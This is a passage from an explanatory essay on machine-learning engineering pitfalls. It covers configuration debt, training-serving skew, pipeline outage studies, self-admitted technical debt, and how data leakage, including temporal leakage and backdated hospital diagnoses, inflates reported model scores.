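Configuration is the settings that tell a system which features to use, which data to select and how to train. In a mature system, it can have more lines than the code. Sculley and colleagues describe a wrongly logged feature that shows why these settings accumulate. Its values were wrong from 14 to 17 September, and fixing the logging on the 18th would not correct the stored records. Those four days are about 1% of a year of training data, but 13% of the data for a model that retrains on the latest 30 days. Every team that uses the feature needs a setting that excludes those dates, and a team that doesn't hear about the fault will train on the bad values.

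Settings also interact. In the other examples, one feature requires extra memory for training, and another is so slow that the system cannot use a third alongside it. Sculley and colleagues want engineers to be able to write a configuration as a small change from the previous one, easily see how two models' configurations differ, and detect settings that have no effect. They also think configurations should go through the same review as code.

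### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew occurs when a system computes a feature one way for its training data and another way in live use. It is easy to create. For training, an engineer runs a large query for several years of records in the hospital's data warehouse. In live use, the system needs one patient's count within a second or so, and another team may write the code for that in another language. Sculley and colleagues list the use of several languages as a warning sign because it often makes testing take more work.

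Suppose the training query counts abnormal results over the past 24 hours, but the live code counts them since midnight. Both are fair readings of "daily abnormal results". If results arrive evenly through the day, the average patient's live count at 2 a.m. is about 0.4 instead of 5, and the model predicts a risk of 2.5% instead of 50%. At 6 p.m. the count is 3.75 and the predicted risk is 27%. The score is almost correct just before midnight, so an engineer who tests the live system in the late evening would find little wrong.

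This fault cannot show up in the test score, because the training query produced the test data too. The warehouse may also contain corrected results where the live system had only preliminary ones, or results that were not yet available at the time of prediction. Sometimes the engineers know about such a difference but cannot remove it. In one example from Sculley and colleagues, a feature is not available in production, so the live system has to use two substitutes.

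One way to prevent skew is to use the same code to compute features for training and for the live system. Another is to save the values that the live system computes and train on those. The second method guarantees that the model trains on the values it will receive, but a new feature has no saved history, so the team may have to wait months before using it. Any errors in the log also end up in the training data, as the four bad days in September show.

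### How often pipelines break

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of operating large pipelines at Google and examined the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and, separately, whether it was specific to distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. Most of the outages were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

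McGlohon reports that 30% of the failures in that review were inherent to machine learning and 40% were inherent to distributed systems, so at least 30% belonged to neither class. *Notes on machine learning in product*, a secondary source, gives the number of outage reports as 96. If that is right, about 29 of the failures were inherent to machine learning.

Bad predictions can come from failures that have nothing to do with learning. McGlohon lists the usual causes as releases that were not properly validated, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. In *SRE for ML*, another Google talk, Underwood (2021) observes that quality problems in a stable model often come from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or the live system's configuration. If the laboratory pipeline stalls overnight, for example, the sepsis model may score patients on yesterday's results. Machine-learning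 pipelines sometimes share feature data, as McGlohon notes, so one such fault can affect several models.

The Google review therefore supports the claim that most problems arise outside the learning code, but gives less support to the idea that machine learning is especially prone to them. McGlohon concludes that machine-learning systems are weird, but no weirder than the other systems Google's engineers maintain.

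The review also covers a single pipeline at a single company, and it includes an outage only if somebody noticed it and wrote a report. A feature that drops to 0 is less likely to be reported than a crashed cluster of computers. Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are first detected in public. Shankar and a co-author, who propose a system for observing live pipelines, add that the true outcomes that would expose a bad prediction often arrive late or never. Silent faults are probably more common than the count of outages suggests, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

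Other studies describe the work of running models without counting the failures. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports from interviews that engineers took turns being on call, wrote rules by hand to block bad outputs, and inspected problems in teams. The researchers had instead expected that engineers could largely automate running a live model. Practitioners writing in ACM Queue call it sobering how little they understand about doing this work well.

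### What developers admit in their comments

Programmers often leave notes in their code about work they have put off, such as "TODO: make efficient". Researchers call these notes self-admitted technical debt and can collect many of them because open-source code is public. In *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2022) began with 9.7 million comment changes in 2,641 Python machine-learning repositories. They used a trained classifier and a list of keywords to select likely examples, removed duplicates and automatically generated text, and ended with 68,820 comments.

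People often cite the study as if the researchers had sorted all 68,820 comments into 23 types, but they sorted a sample of 856 by hand. They assigned 556 machine-learning labels and arranged the 23 types in nine groups. The largest group was data dependency:

| Group | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data dependency | 170 | 30.6% |
| Code dependency | 127 | 22.8% |
| Awareness (gaps in the developer's knowledge) | 97 | 17.4% |
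| Modularity | 55 | 9.9% |
| Configurable options | 51 | 9.2% |
| Four smaller groups | 56 | 10.1% |

The term "data dependency" has a different meaning in this study, so the result does not confirm that dependence on data from other systems is the main burden. The group contains three types: settings for processing data, settings for storing data, and the use of bare numbers and text where richer types would be safer. The researchers created the first two by splitting up the configuration debt of the 2015 paper. None of the three is about an input that another team might change or that the model does not need. In typical comments, such as "TODO: normalize true states" and "FIXME: Only keeping the first label", developers plan to improve their own code. Nearly half of the data-dependency labels, 82 of 170, came from the preprocessing stage. The study is good evidence that developers of machine-learning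 software put off a lot of work on data preparation, but it provides little evidence about how often suppliers of data cause trouble.

OBrien and colleagues also found that data-dependency notes seemed relatively easy to clear. Developers usually removed them after fewer commits (saved sets of changes) and with smaller edits than most other kinds of notes. Repairing a silent fault in the laboratory's data would be a very different problem.

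Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, ran a classifier over the comments in 318 machine-learning projects and 318 other Python projects. In 100 random samples of 100,000 comments from each group, the median share of comments admitting technical debt was 1.9% for the machine-learning projects and 0.9% for the others. The common statement that machine-learning projects carry twice as much debt comes from this result. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the comparison with 159 of the same machine-learning projects and a new set of 159 others, and found a much smaller gap.

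| Comparison | Machine learning | Other software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, random samples | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| Bhatia and colleagues, all comments | 3.5% | 2% | 1.75 |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | 4.10% | 3.23% | 1.27 |

The first two rows both show a higher share for machine learning, but they are inconsistent, because random samples should give roughly the same shares as the comments they come from. The finding that machine learning has a higher share is fairly secure, but "twice" is the highest of three estimates. The 2026 study also found that 53.4% of machine-learning files had contained an admission at some point, compared with 50.8% of other files. Projects built on language models had an admission in 3.95% of their comments, about the same as other machine-learning projects. Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks*,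 plan a similar count for software that runs AI agents.

The classifiers make many mistakes. Bhatia and colleagues read 611 of the comments that their classifier had selected from machine-learning projects, and about 40% were false alarms or too vague to classify. Selvanayagam and colleagues found that 44% of 377 selected comments from language-model projects were false alarms. Neither team did the same check on the other software. Bhatia and colleagues assume that the errors are similar for both kinds of software, which is plausible, but a modest difference in the error rate could explain much of a gap of 1.27.

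A higher share of admissions may also reflect a project's age and pace more than its use of machine learning. Bhatia and colleagues found that the machine-learning projects were younger, that each commit changed more code, and that the first admission typically appeared within 10 days of a file's creation. Four years later, Selvanayagam and colleagues reported a median of 441 days, which they attribute to the projects having matured and dropped many experimental files.

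Even a perfect classifier would find only what developers chose to write down. A team that records its shortcuts carefully will appear to have more debt than one that doesn't. Developers can also delete a comment before fixing the problem, or leave it in place afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly exclude debt in the data and trained models from their study. Comments are also unlikely to reveal the faults in the laboratory example, because the technician who adds the HH flag never opens the sepsis code, and the engineer who maintains that code doesn't know there is a problem to record.

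## Data leakage: its kinds and how much each inflates results

Most faults in the laboratory's data make the sepsis model's live predictions worse, so a doctor may complain. Data leakage is easier to miss because it makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use, and few people question a good test score.

### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target, or label, "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Most later work starts from this definition. Whether information is legitimate depends on what the model predicts and when it has to predict it. The antibiotics feature that spoils a sepsis warning is legitimate in a model that predicts which patients already in treatment will recover, because the doctor knows the dose by then. An engineer therefore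 has to know what the model is for to tell whether a column leaks.

Kaufman and colleagues distinguish two routes for leakage. Illegitimate information can enter through a feature, such as a billing code that a clerk adds after the diagnosis, or through the training examples, such as when they include some test patients. They recommend considering what information is legitimate to use when managing the data, then keeping a "learn-predict separation", in which nothing the model learns from depends on the cases used to evaluate it. They wrote after disputes over leakage in several public prediction contests, where outside organisers had prepared the data. In one of these, the 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge, contestants had to predict links between anonymised accounts. Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues won by matching many of the accounts to a public website, where they could look up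 the links.

Narayanan later surveyed leakage in scientific research with Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe leakage as a spurious relationship between features and target that arises from the way researchers collect, sample or prepare their data. The relationship does not exist in the population that the researchers make claims about, so the test score is usually too high. They sort leakage into eight types:

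| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers fit a sepsis model to 5,000 admissions and report its accuracy on the same 5,000 |
| Preparing training and test data together | An engineer copies the rare septic patients to balance the data and only then splits it, so copies of one patient fall on both sides |
| Choosing features on training and test data | A biologist picks the 50 genes that best separate all the patients from all the healthy people, then tests a model on some of them |
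| Duplicates | Two merged databases hold the same admission, and one copy falls on each side of the split |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether people take drugs for high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | A model learns from admissions in 2024, and its engineers test it on admissions in 2022 |
| Dependence between training and test data | Tissue images from one patient fall on both sides, although the claim is about new patients |
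| Sampling bias in the test data | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The blood-pressure, tissue and autism examples come from published studies. Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also inflates scores, though they acknowledge that earlier writers did not. In the autism study, no information about the test cases reaches the model, but the test is too easy because it leaves out borderline cases. Calling this leakage makes sense for someone deciding whether to believe a result, but less for someone repairing a pipeline, because the researchers would have to put those cases back, and deleting a feature or splitting the data again would not help.

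### The luck of the winner

Reporting only the best test score among several models inflates the result, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models that guess at random, each with a 50% chance of being right on each of 100 test cases. A single model's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model's expected accuracy is 50 + 1.87 × 5, or about 59%. There is a 44% chance that at least one of the 20 scores 60% or more.

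With 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation falls to half a point, and the best of the 20 scores about 51%. The table gives the expected accuracy of the best useless model for other numbers of attempts and cases:

| Models tried | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |

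The number of test cases affects the best score far more than the number of models tried. Trying ten times as many models raises the best score on 100 cases from 57.7% to 62.5%, while using a hundred times as many cases removes most of the gain.

The calculation assumes that the models' scores are independent. Real models trained on the same data tend to get the same cases right, so chance separates their scores less. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, and the best of 20 scores about 55% on 100 cases. Real models also differ in quality, so the winner on the test data may truly be better than the others, although its score is still too high.

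### Measurements on 2,047 datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much different kinds of leakage inflate results on real data. Roth collected 2,047 datasets, mostly from the public repository OpenML, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features. For each kind of leakage, Roth ran a correct procedure and a leaky version on the same dataset, with the same five-part cross-validation and random seed, and took the difference in AUROC. Roth ran 28 such experiments and another on data with dates. Most of the experiments used logistic regression and random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features.

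| Fault | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features with all the data | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing the features with all the data | −0.007 |
| Choosing when to stop training by the test score | +0.008 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test rows included | +0.021 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 |
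| Duplicating 10% of rows across the split | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Splitting at random in datasets with real dates | +0.023 |

#### Preparing the features

Textbooks advise engineers to scale features using only the training data. Scaling usually means subtracting a feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, 800 of them in the training set. The mean lactate of the 800 will typically differ from the mean of all 1,000 by about 1.6% of a standard deviation, since √(1/800 − 1/1,000) is 0.016. Using the mean of all 1,000 shifts every patient's lactate value by the same small amount, and the calculation never uses the labels.

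Roth tested nine faults of this kind, and eight changed AUROC by at most 0.005, the limit Roth's summary gives for all nine. The other, a chain of three preparation steps, lowered AUROC by 0.007, making the model look slightly worse. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found similarly small effects in a separate benchmark of 600 paired runs on eight datasets, two of them synthetic. Scaling with all the data changed AUROC by −0.0001 on average, and filling gaps with medians from all the data changed it by −0.001. Sharma notes that other researchers have shown that preparation without labels can bias a result in either direction, so these figures apply to the steps and datasets in the benchmark. Preparing features using only the training data is still the right habit, and standard software does it with no extra work.

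#### Choosing by test score

Choosing models by test score had a much larger effect. Roth pooled 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees. The faulty procedure drew ten and kept the one with the best test score, while the correct procedure drew one at random. The faulty procedure scored higher on 92% of the datasets, by 0.040 on average. The gain was 0.022 with five configurations and 0.044 with all 19.

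This comparison mixes luck with real merit, because the best of ten configurations is probably a better model than one picked at random. To separate the two, Roth used runs that differ only in random seed. These are equally good models, so the best seed's lead should be pure luck. Roth estimates that luck accounts for 88% of the gain from choosing configurations on 2,000 rows but only 10% on 10,000 rows. Even on 100,000 rows a gain of 0.035 remains, which Roth attributes to random forests being better than logistic regression on those datasets.

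The seed figures are less reliable than the rest of the study. In one experiment, reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045. In another, it added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with any seed. If 0.016 is closer to the truth, the same calculation would attribute about 40% of the gain from choosing configurations at typical dataset sizes to luck. The seed effect also fell from 0.059 on 2,000 rows to 0.007 on 5,000. If luck shrank inversely with the square root of the number of rows, the effect would have fallen only to about 0.037. The group of datasets changed between those two sizes, which may explain part of the drop.

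When the faulty procedure had only one configuration to choose from, both procedures were picking at random, yet the faulty one scored 0.021 lower on average. Roth attributes this to noise, but the gap is about 25 times its standard error, so the two procedures must have differed in some other way. The 0.040 figure could therefore be wrong by a couple of hundredths. The safest reading is that choosing on the test data adds a few hundredths of AUROC with a couple of thousand rows, and more with fewer. On 50 rows, the gain was 0.115.

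Error bars give little protection against choosing a model that scored well by chance. Roth computed the usual 95% confidence interval from five-fold cross-validation on each dataset, and it contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time.

#### Labels inside features

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of the cases in it. For example, a sepsis pipeline might replace the name of a patient's family doctor with the share of that doctor's patients who had sepsis. Suppose a doctor has two patients in the data, one of them a test patient. The test patient's own label makes up half of the feature, so the share is at least 50% if that patient had sepsis and at most 50% if not.

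Sharma tested this by adding a categorical variable unrelated to the outcome. Computing the average label for each category with the test rows included raised AUROC by 0.024 over the eight datasets, close to the 0.021 that Roth found with real categories. For logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 when a category held about two rows and 0.006 when it held about fifty, because each patient's own label has less weight in a larger category.

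#### Duplicated rows

The more a model memorises its training data, the more duplicates inflate its test accuracy. A model that gets 70% of new cases right and remembers every training row will score 73% if 10% of the test rows also appear in the training data (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100), and 79% if 30% do. A decision tree with no size limit comes close to this, because it keeps splitting until nearly every training row has its own branch, and an exact copy of a row follows the same branch.

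In Roth's experiments, decision trees gained the most from duplicates, followed by nearest-neighbour models, which look up the most similar training rows. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple method, gained the least. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so it can't store individual patients. Duplicates inflated results for decision trees by 0.011 more than for logistic regression when 5% of rows had duplicates, and by 0.064 more when 30% did. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training data, random forests gained 0.026 and logistic regression gained 0.007.

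Engineers sometimes create the duplicates themselves. If only 5% of patients have sepsis, an engineer may oversample, copying the septic patients' rows until the two groups are the same size. Oversampling before the split added 0.247 to AUROC on 50 rows and 0.069 on 2,000. A popular alternative called SMOTE creates new rows between existing ones, and Roth found that it inflated scores just as much.

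#### Time, and the limits of the study

Roth's main experiments all split the rows at random, so they could not detect harm from random splitting itself. For data with dates, Roth compared a random split with training on earlier rows and testing on later ones, keeping the training sets the same size. On 92 datasets of currency prices, where past prices barely help predict future ones, the difference was −0.006. On 14 other datasets with real dates, random splitting added 0.023 on average and raised the score on eight. For one of the 14, card fraud, it added 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on all 284,000. If the average includes the larger figure, using the smaller one instead would lower the average to about 0.015.

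Roth, the sole author, chose the datasets, made the predictions and ran the experiments, using language models as the main tools for analysis and writing. Roth also develops a software package that blocks several of these faults. Roth divided the datasets in half and found that every effect in one half reappeared in the other, but nobody else has repeated the study, and the raw results were not public when it appeared. Sharma's smaller benchmark supports the finding that preparation without labels matters much less than duplicates or the use of test labels. Neither benchmark covers neural networks. Roth's datasets are mostly clean academic tables of independent rows, with few medical records or logs from live systems, and Roth advises checking the preparation faults in clinical work before neglecting them there. All the faults were planted on purpose, and accidental ones may be larger or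 smaller.

### More features than patients

Selecting features using the test labels inflated AUROC only slightly in most of Roth's datasets. It added 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10.

Gene-activity studies have hundreds of features for every row. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) reanalysed blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without. Each sample had 22,277 gene-activity measurements, called probes, or about 380 per person. The researchers ranked the probes by how strongly they differed between the two groups and kept the top 50. In one version they ranked the probes using all 59 people before splitting the data, and in the other they used only the training people in each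 round of cross-validation. They also tried ranking by variance, which does not use the diagnosis.

| How they chose the 50 probes | Model | AUROC, chosen from all 59 people | AUROC, chosen from training people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | Elastic net | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| Difference between the groups | Random forest | 0.963 | 0.747 |
| Variance | Elastic net | 0.502 | 0.518 |

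Elastic net is a form of logistic regression that shrinks weights and drops weak features. A sound evaluation shows that the model is modestly useful, while the faulty one makes it look like an almost perfect blood test for Parkinson's disease. With only 59 people, the size of the gap is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.48.

Picking the best of many probes, like picking the best of many models, favors those that did well by chance. Even if no gene had anything to do with Parkinson's disease, each of the best 50 of 22,277 probes would separate the two groups at least as strongly as a single probe would by chance about once in 450 tries. When the ranking includes the test people, those chance differences hold for them too, so the model appears to work on them. Most of the differences disappear in the test people if they are left out of the ranking. Ranking by variance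 did no harm because it ignores the diagnosis.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis found another problem that correct selection does not remove. The sample file names showed that people had joined the study in different groups. Among patients alone, gene activity predicted recruitment group with an AUROC of 0.906. Nearly everyone in one group was a patient, so a model could score well on diagnosis by recognising the group. Among the 36 people from groups that included both patients and healthy people, the AUROC for diagnosis was still 0.838, which suggests the signal is real, although the interval runs from 0.63 to 1.

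The same audit covered voice recordings, several from each person. AUROC was 0.892 when the researchers split the recordings at random and 0.693 when they kept all of each person's recordings on the same side of the split.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that had looked for errors in a field's use of machine learning. The papers covered 17 fields and found errors in 294 studies, with leakage in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan continued the list on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its table, last updated in May 2024, lists 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

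These counts do not give the share of all studies with leakage. Where reviewers reported how many studies they had examined, the share with faults varied widely, from 156 of 171 in a review of legal research to 18 of 122 in one of brain imaging. Some of the listed papers examined only one or two studies that were already under suspicion. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, from the same two researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, calls the total a vast underestimate because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample. It also suggests that most of the fields on the list are medical because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work.

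A study affected by leakage can still have reached a correct conclusion. Princeton University's page says only that the evidence in such studies falls short of the accepted standard or that the claim holds more narrowly than the researchers thought, whereas Roth describes the results of the 294 papers as invalidated.

#### Reading emotions from a watermelon

In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 papers that try to recognise emotions from electrical brain recordings. All the papers used DEAP, a public dataset of 32 people watching 40 one-minute music videos, and most were among the most cited of their year. The reviewers looked for four faults and found at least one in 88 papers. The most common, in 58 papers, was cutting each one-minute recording into pieces and putting pieces of the same recording in both the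 training and test data. Of the 37 papers that reduced the number of features, 27 used the whole dataset to do so, including the test data, and only two clearly did it correctly. Only eight papers linked to code or models, so the reviewers judged mainly from the text and some of their verdicts may be wrong.

Khan and colleagues then reproduced the faults. When they cut recordings into one-second pieces and split the pieces at random, a simple model told pleasant from unpleasant videos with nearly 100% accuracy. When they kept the pieces of each recording together, accuracy was about 52%, close to chance. They also fitted a recording cap to a watermelon, took 40 one-minute recordings and gave them random labels. Cutting up these recordings and splitting the pieces at random inflated accuracy in much the same way. Using the test data to tune the model's settings gave 77.6% accuracy on the watermelon,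 against 50.5% with proper tuning. With only 40 recordings to classify, accuracy can vary a lot by chance from one setting to another, and tuning on the test data picks the settings that happen to score well.

Another audit found even more faults, but it is weaker evidence about leakage. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. It found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. It counted weaknesses in design and reporting of every kind, so the total is a poor measure of how many scores are too high. Its sample is better than most, however, because it was drawn at random from an estimated 1,585 experiments, whereas Khan and colleagues favoured highly cited papers.

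### The civil-war studies

Political scientists try to predict where civil war will break out from features such as national income, poverty and form of government. For decades they used logistic regression. Several later papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests, were far better, and some claimed near-perfect predictions.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on predicting civil war and found 124. They kept the 12 that made such predictions, tested them on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four appeared in leading journals. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in that way, and the fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome.

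After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four cases. In the fourth, their advantage in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had inflated the simple models' scores too, but the complex models gained more because they fit accidental patterns more easily, as the decision trees did with duplicated rows. Leakage can therefore also change which model looks best.

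Filling in missing values greatly inflated results here but barely did so in Sharma's benchmark. The two results are compatible because Sharma filled each gap with the median of its column, which uses no labels. Other methods estimate a missing value from all the other columns, and if the outcome is one of them, the filled-in value contains information about the outcome.

Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the model's AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Kapoor and Narayanan found that this model was not significantly better than the simpler ones its creators had compared it with. These findings remove the published evidence that complex models help to predict wars, but they don't prove that such models can't help.

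### Why leakage escapes notice

Engineers tend to look for mistakes when a score falls but not when it rises, which can inflate results. Suppose a team makes ten mistakes in a year, five that lower the test AUROC by 0.02 each and five that raise it by 0.02 each. If the team left all ten in place, they would roughly cancel out. If it fixes only the five that lower the score, the score could be as much as 0.10 too high at the end of the year. The true excess would probably be smaller, because Roth found that several leaks together usually add less than the sum of their separate effects.

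People become suspicious when a score is implausibly good. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker who work on software that interprets camera images for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. One had pooled the images from all the vehicles and split them at random, so near-identical images ended up in both the training and test sets. Another became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which it had little data. Those who had met leakage in industry said they caught it in pilot projects, long before production, but the interviews can only reveal the leaks that somebody noticed. An AUROC of 0.998 from the blood of 59 people should worry any reader, but a leak that raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 would not.

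Reading a paper is often not enough to find leakage. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught any of the errors in the civil-war papers by reading them, and Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code and data. Other researchers had cited a cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in it, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. Citations don't show that a result has been checked, and Kapoor and Narayanan point to evidence that scientists cite findings that fail to replicate more often than those that hold up.

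Leakage usually becomes apparent when a model is used on new cases, which is why engineers often test a model on a small scale before they launch it. A hospital that compared its sepsis model's predictions with patient outcomes could discover an inflated AUROC within months. Most scientific models are never put into use, so an inflated result can go unnoticed until another researcher reruns the analysis.

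## Leakage through time and through repeated records

A sepsis model that makes a prediction at 8 p.m. can use only what staff have entered by 8 p.m. Its training data come from finished records, which also contain what staff learned later, so engineers have to work out what a doctor could have known at each past moment. This is difficult for data such as laboratory results, which have both an event time, when staff take the blood sample, and an availability time, when the laboratory stores the result and a doctor or model can first read it.

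### Event time and availability time

*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts hospital records into patient histories for models. One example comes from MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston. Staff took a blood sample 40.10 hours after a patient's admission, and the laboratory stored the thyroid and vitamin B12 results at hour 48.07. A model's prediction was due at hour 44.08, four hours after staff took the sample but four hours before anyone could read the results. For another patient, the laboratory stored the result of a lung-fluid test two months after staff took the sample.

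According to its documentation, MIMIC's *labevents* table has two time columns. The first usually records when staff acquired the sample, and the second records when the result would have been available to them. In a sample of 100 MIMIC patients, Yang and colleagues found that availability time was later than event time for 71% of the events that had a time. Two earlier conversions of the same records into standard research formats had no separate field for availability time, so a researcher using either one cannot tell which results were still pending at a given moment.

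Yang and colleagues include an event in a prediction at time τ only if both of its times have passed:

event time ≤ τ and availability time ≤ τ

The second condition is usually enough on its own, because staff record most things after they happen. The first is needed for records that they enter in advance, such as an operation booked for tomorrow.

### How a point-in-time join works

A point-in-time join is a way of combining tables that applies this rule to every prediction separately. Suppose the patient in the example had three thyroid tests:

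| Result | Sample taken (hour) | Result stored (hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 20.00 | 27.50 |
| 9.8 | 40.10 | 48.07 |
| 6.0 | 60.00 | 66.20 |

The software builds the thyroid feature for the prediction at hour 44.08 as follows:

1. It finds all the thyroid results with this patient's number.
2. It drops results from samples taken after hour 44.08, which removes 6.0.
3. It drops results stored after hour 44.08, which removes 9.8.
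4. It takes the most recent result that remains, 2.1, or leaves a blank if that result is older than a limit the engineer has set.

An ordinary join matches rows by patient number alone and returns all three results. An engineer who keeps the latest one gets 6.0, from a sample that staff took 16 hours after the prediction. If the engineer first drops samples taken after the prediction, the latest result is 9.8, but the live model would have had 2.1.

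Standard tools can introduce the same error. Feast is an open-source feature store, a shared system for storing model inputs. According to Feast's *Point-in-time joins*, its join checks only the event time unless the engineer turns on an option that also checks when each value was created. Without that option, the training data can include values that someone filled in or corrected after the prediction.

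Many databases do not record availability times. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) describes a join that allows for the expected delay of the source data. If thyroid results usually take eight hours, for example, the join would ignore samples less than eight hours old. This works for typical results but not for slow ones like the lung-fluid test. Yang and colleagues use the event time when there is no availability time, and flag the record. They had to do this for 11% of timed events in MIMIC and for nearly all of them in a private dataset from Colorado, so the second condition had almost no effect there.

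Corrections are even harder to handle. If the laboratory overwrites a 9.8 with an 8.9, no join can recover the value that doctors saw at the time. Some databases avoid this by keeping every version of a fact, along with when it was true and when the database received it. Yang and colleagues' software does not track revisions.

The order of the steps also matters, because averaging a patient's lactate over the whole stay before joining it to the predictions leaves no single timestamp to check. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting students' results from online course logs, recommends cutting off every source at the prediction time before any joining or averaging. The software then records the latest timestamp behind each group of features and stops if one is later than the prediction time.

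Programmers can also test a pipeline without knowing where a leak might be. Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, built a system to detect money laundering in simulated payments. One test replaced every event from a given moment onwards with different events and checked that no feature computed for an earlier moment changed. Another compared the features computed for training with those computed for live use. Together they found three faults that had passed code review:

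- The count of an account's earlier payments was 1 instead of 0 for its first payment.
- The live code confused the money an account sent with the money it received.
- The live code counted payments made in the same millisecond as earlier ones.

Abolfadl writes that all three would have inflated the results but does not report by how much. Only the last clearly leaks information from the future.

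### Backdated diagnoses

Diagnosis codes are the best-studied case. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, the hospital bills for diagnoses at discharge, after trained staff have read the signed notes. The table has no time column, so an engineer who needs a time for each row may use the time of admission. A model making predictions on the first day then has access to diagnoses from the whole stay.

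Yang and colleagues measured the effect in 131,007 MIMIC patients, using each patient's first stay of at least 72 hours. As a proxy for death in hospital, they used a recorded date of death no later than one day after discharge, which 3.2% of patients had. The model was a logistic regression on counts of each kind of record in the patient's history. They trained one version on records that met both time conditions and another on records in which all the stay's diagnoses were timestamped at admission. They tested both on other patients, with predictions made six hours after admission.

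| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available | 0.642 |
| Only what was available | Only what was available | 0.829 |

A team that backdated the diagnoses would report 0.965 and get 0.642 in use. Part of the gap comes from the lost information. But a model trained on the available records reaches 0.829 on the same test, so training on the backdated diagnoses also made the model worse.

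Because of entanglement, a leaked feature changes the weights a model gives its other features. Suppose that a patient's risk is 3a + g + noise, where a is a cardiac arrest later in the stay and g is age, both rescaled to have variance 1 and unrelated to each other. Lactate on admission has a correlation of 0.5 with a, and it is related to risk only because it gives early warning of an arrest. A model trained with the arrest code gives it a weight of 3, age a weight of 1 and lactate a weight of 0, because lactate adds nothing once the arrest is known. This model explains a variance of 3² + 1² = 10 in testing. A model trained without the code gives lactate a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and explains 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. In live use the arrest has not happened yet, so the first model can use only age and explains a variance of 1, less than a third of what the second model explains, although it explained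 about three times as much in testing. Removing the code from the live system would not help, because the model would still give lactate no weight, so it has to be retrained without the code.

Yang and colleagues' features also counted codes from earlier admissions, which may have made things worse. If a model learns from backdated records that a respiratory failure code often means death, it will give the same weight to a code from last year, even though the patient survived that stay.

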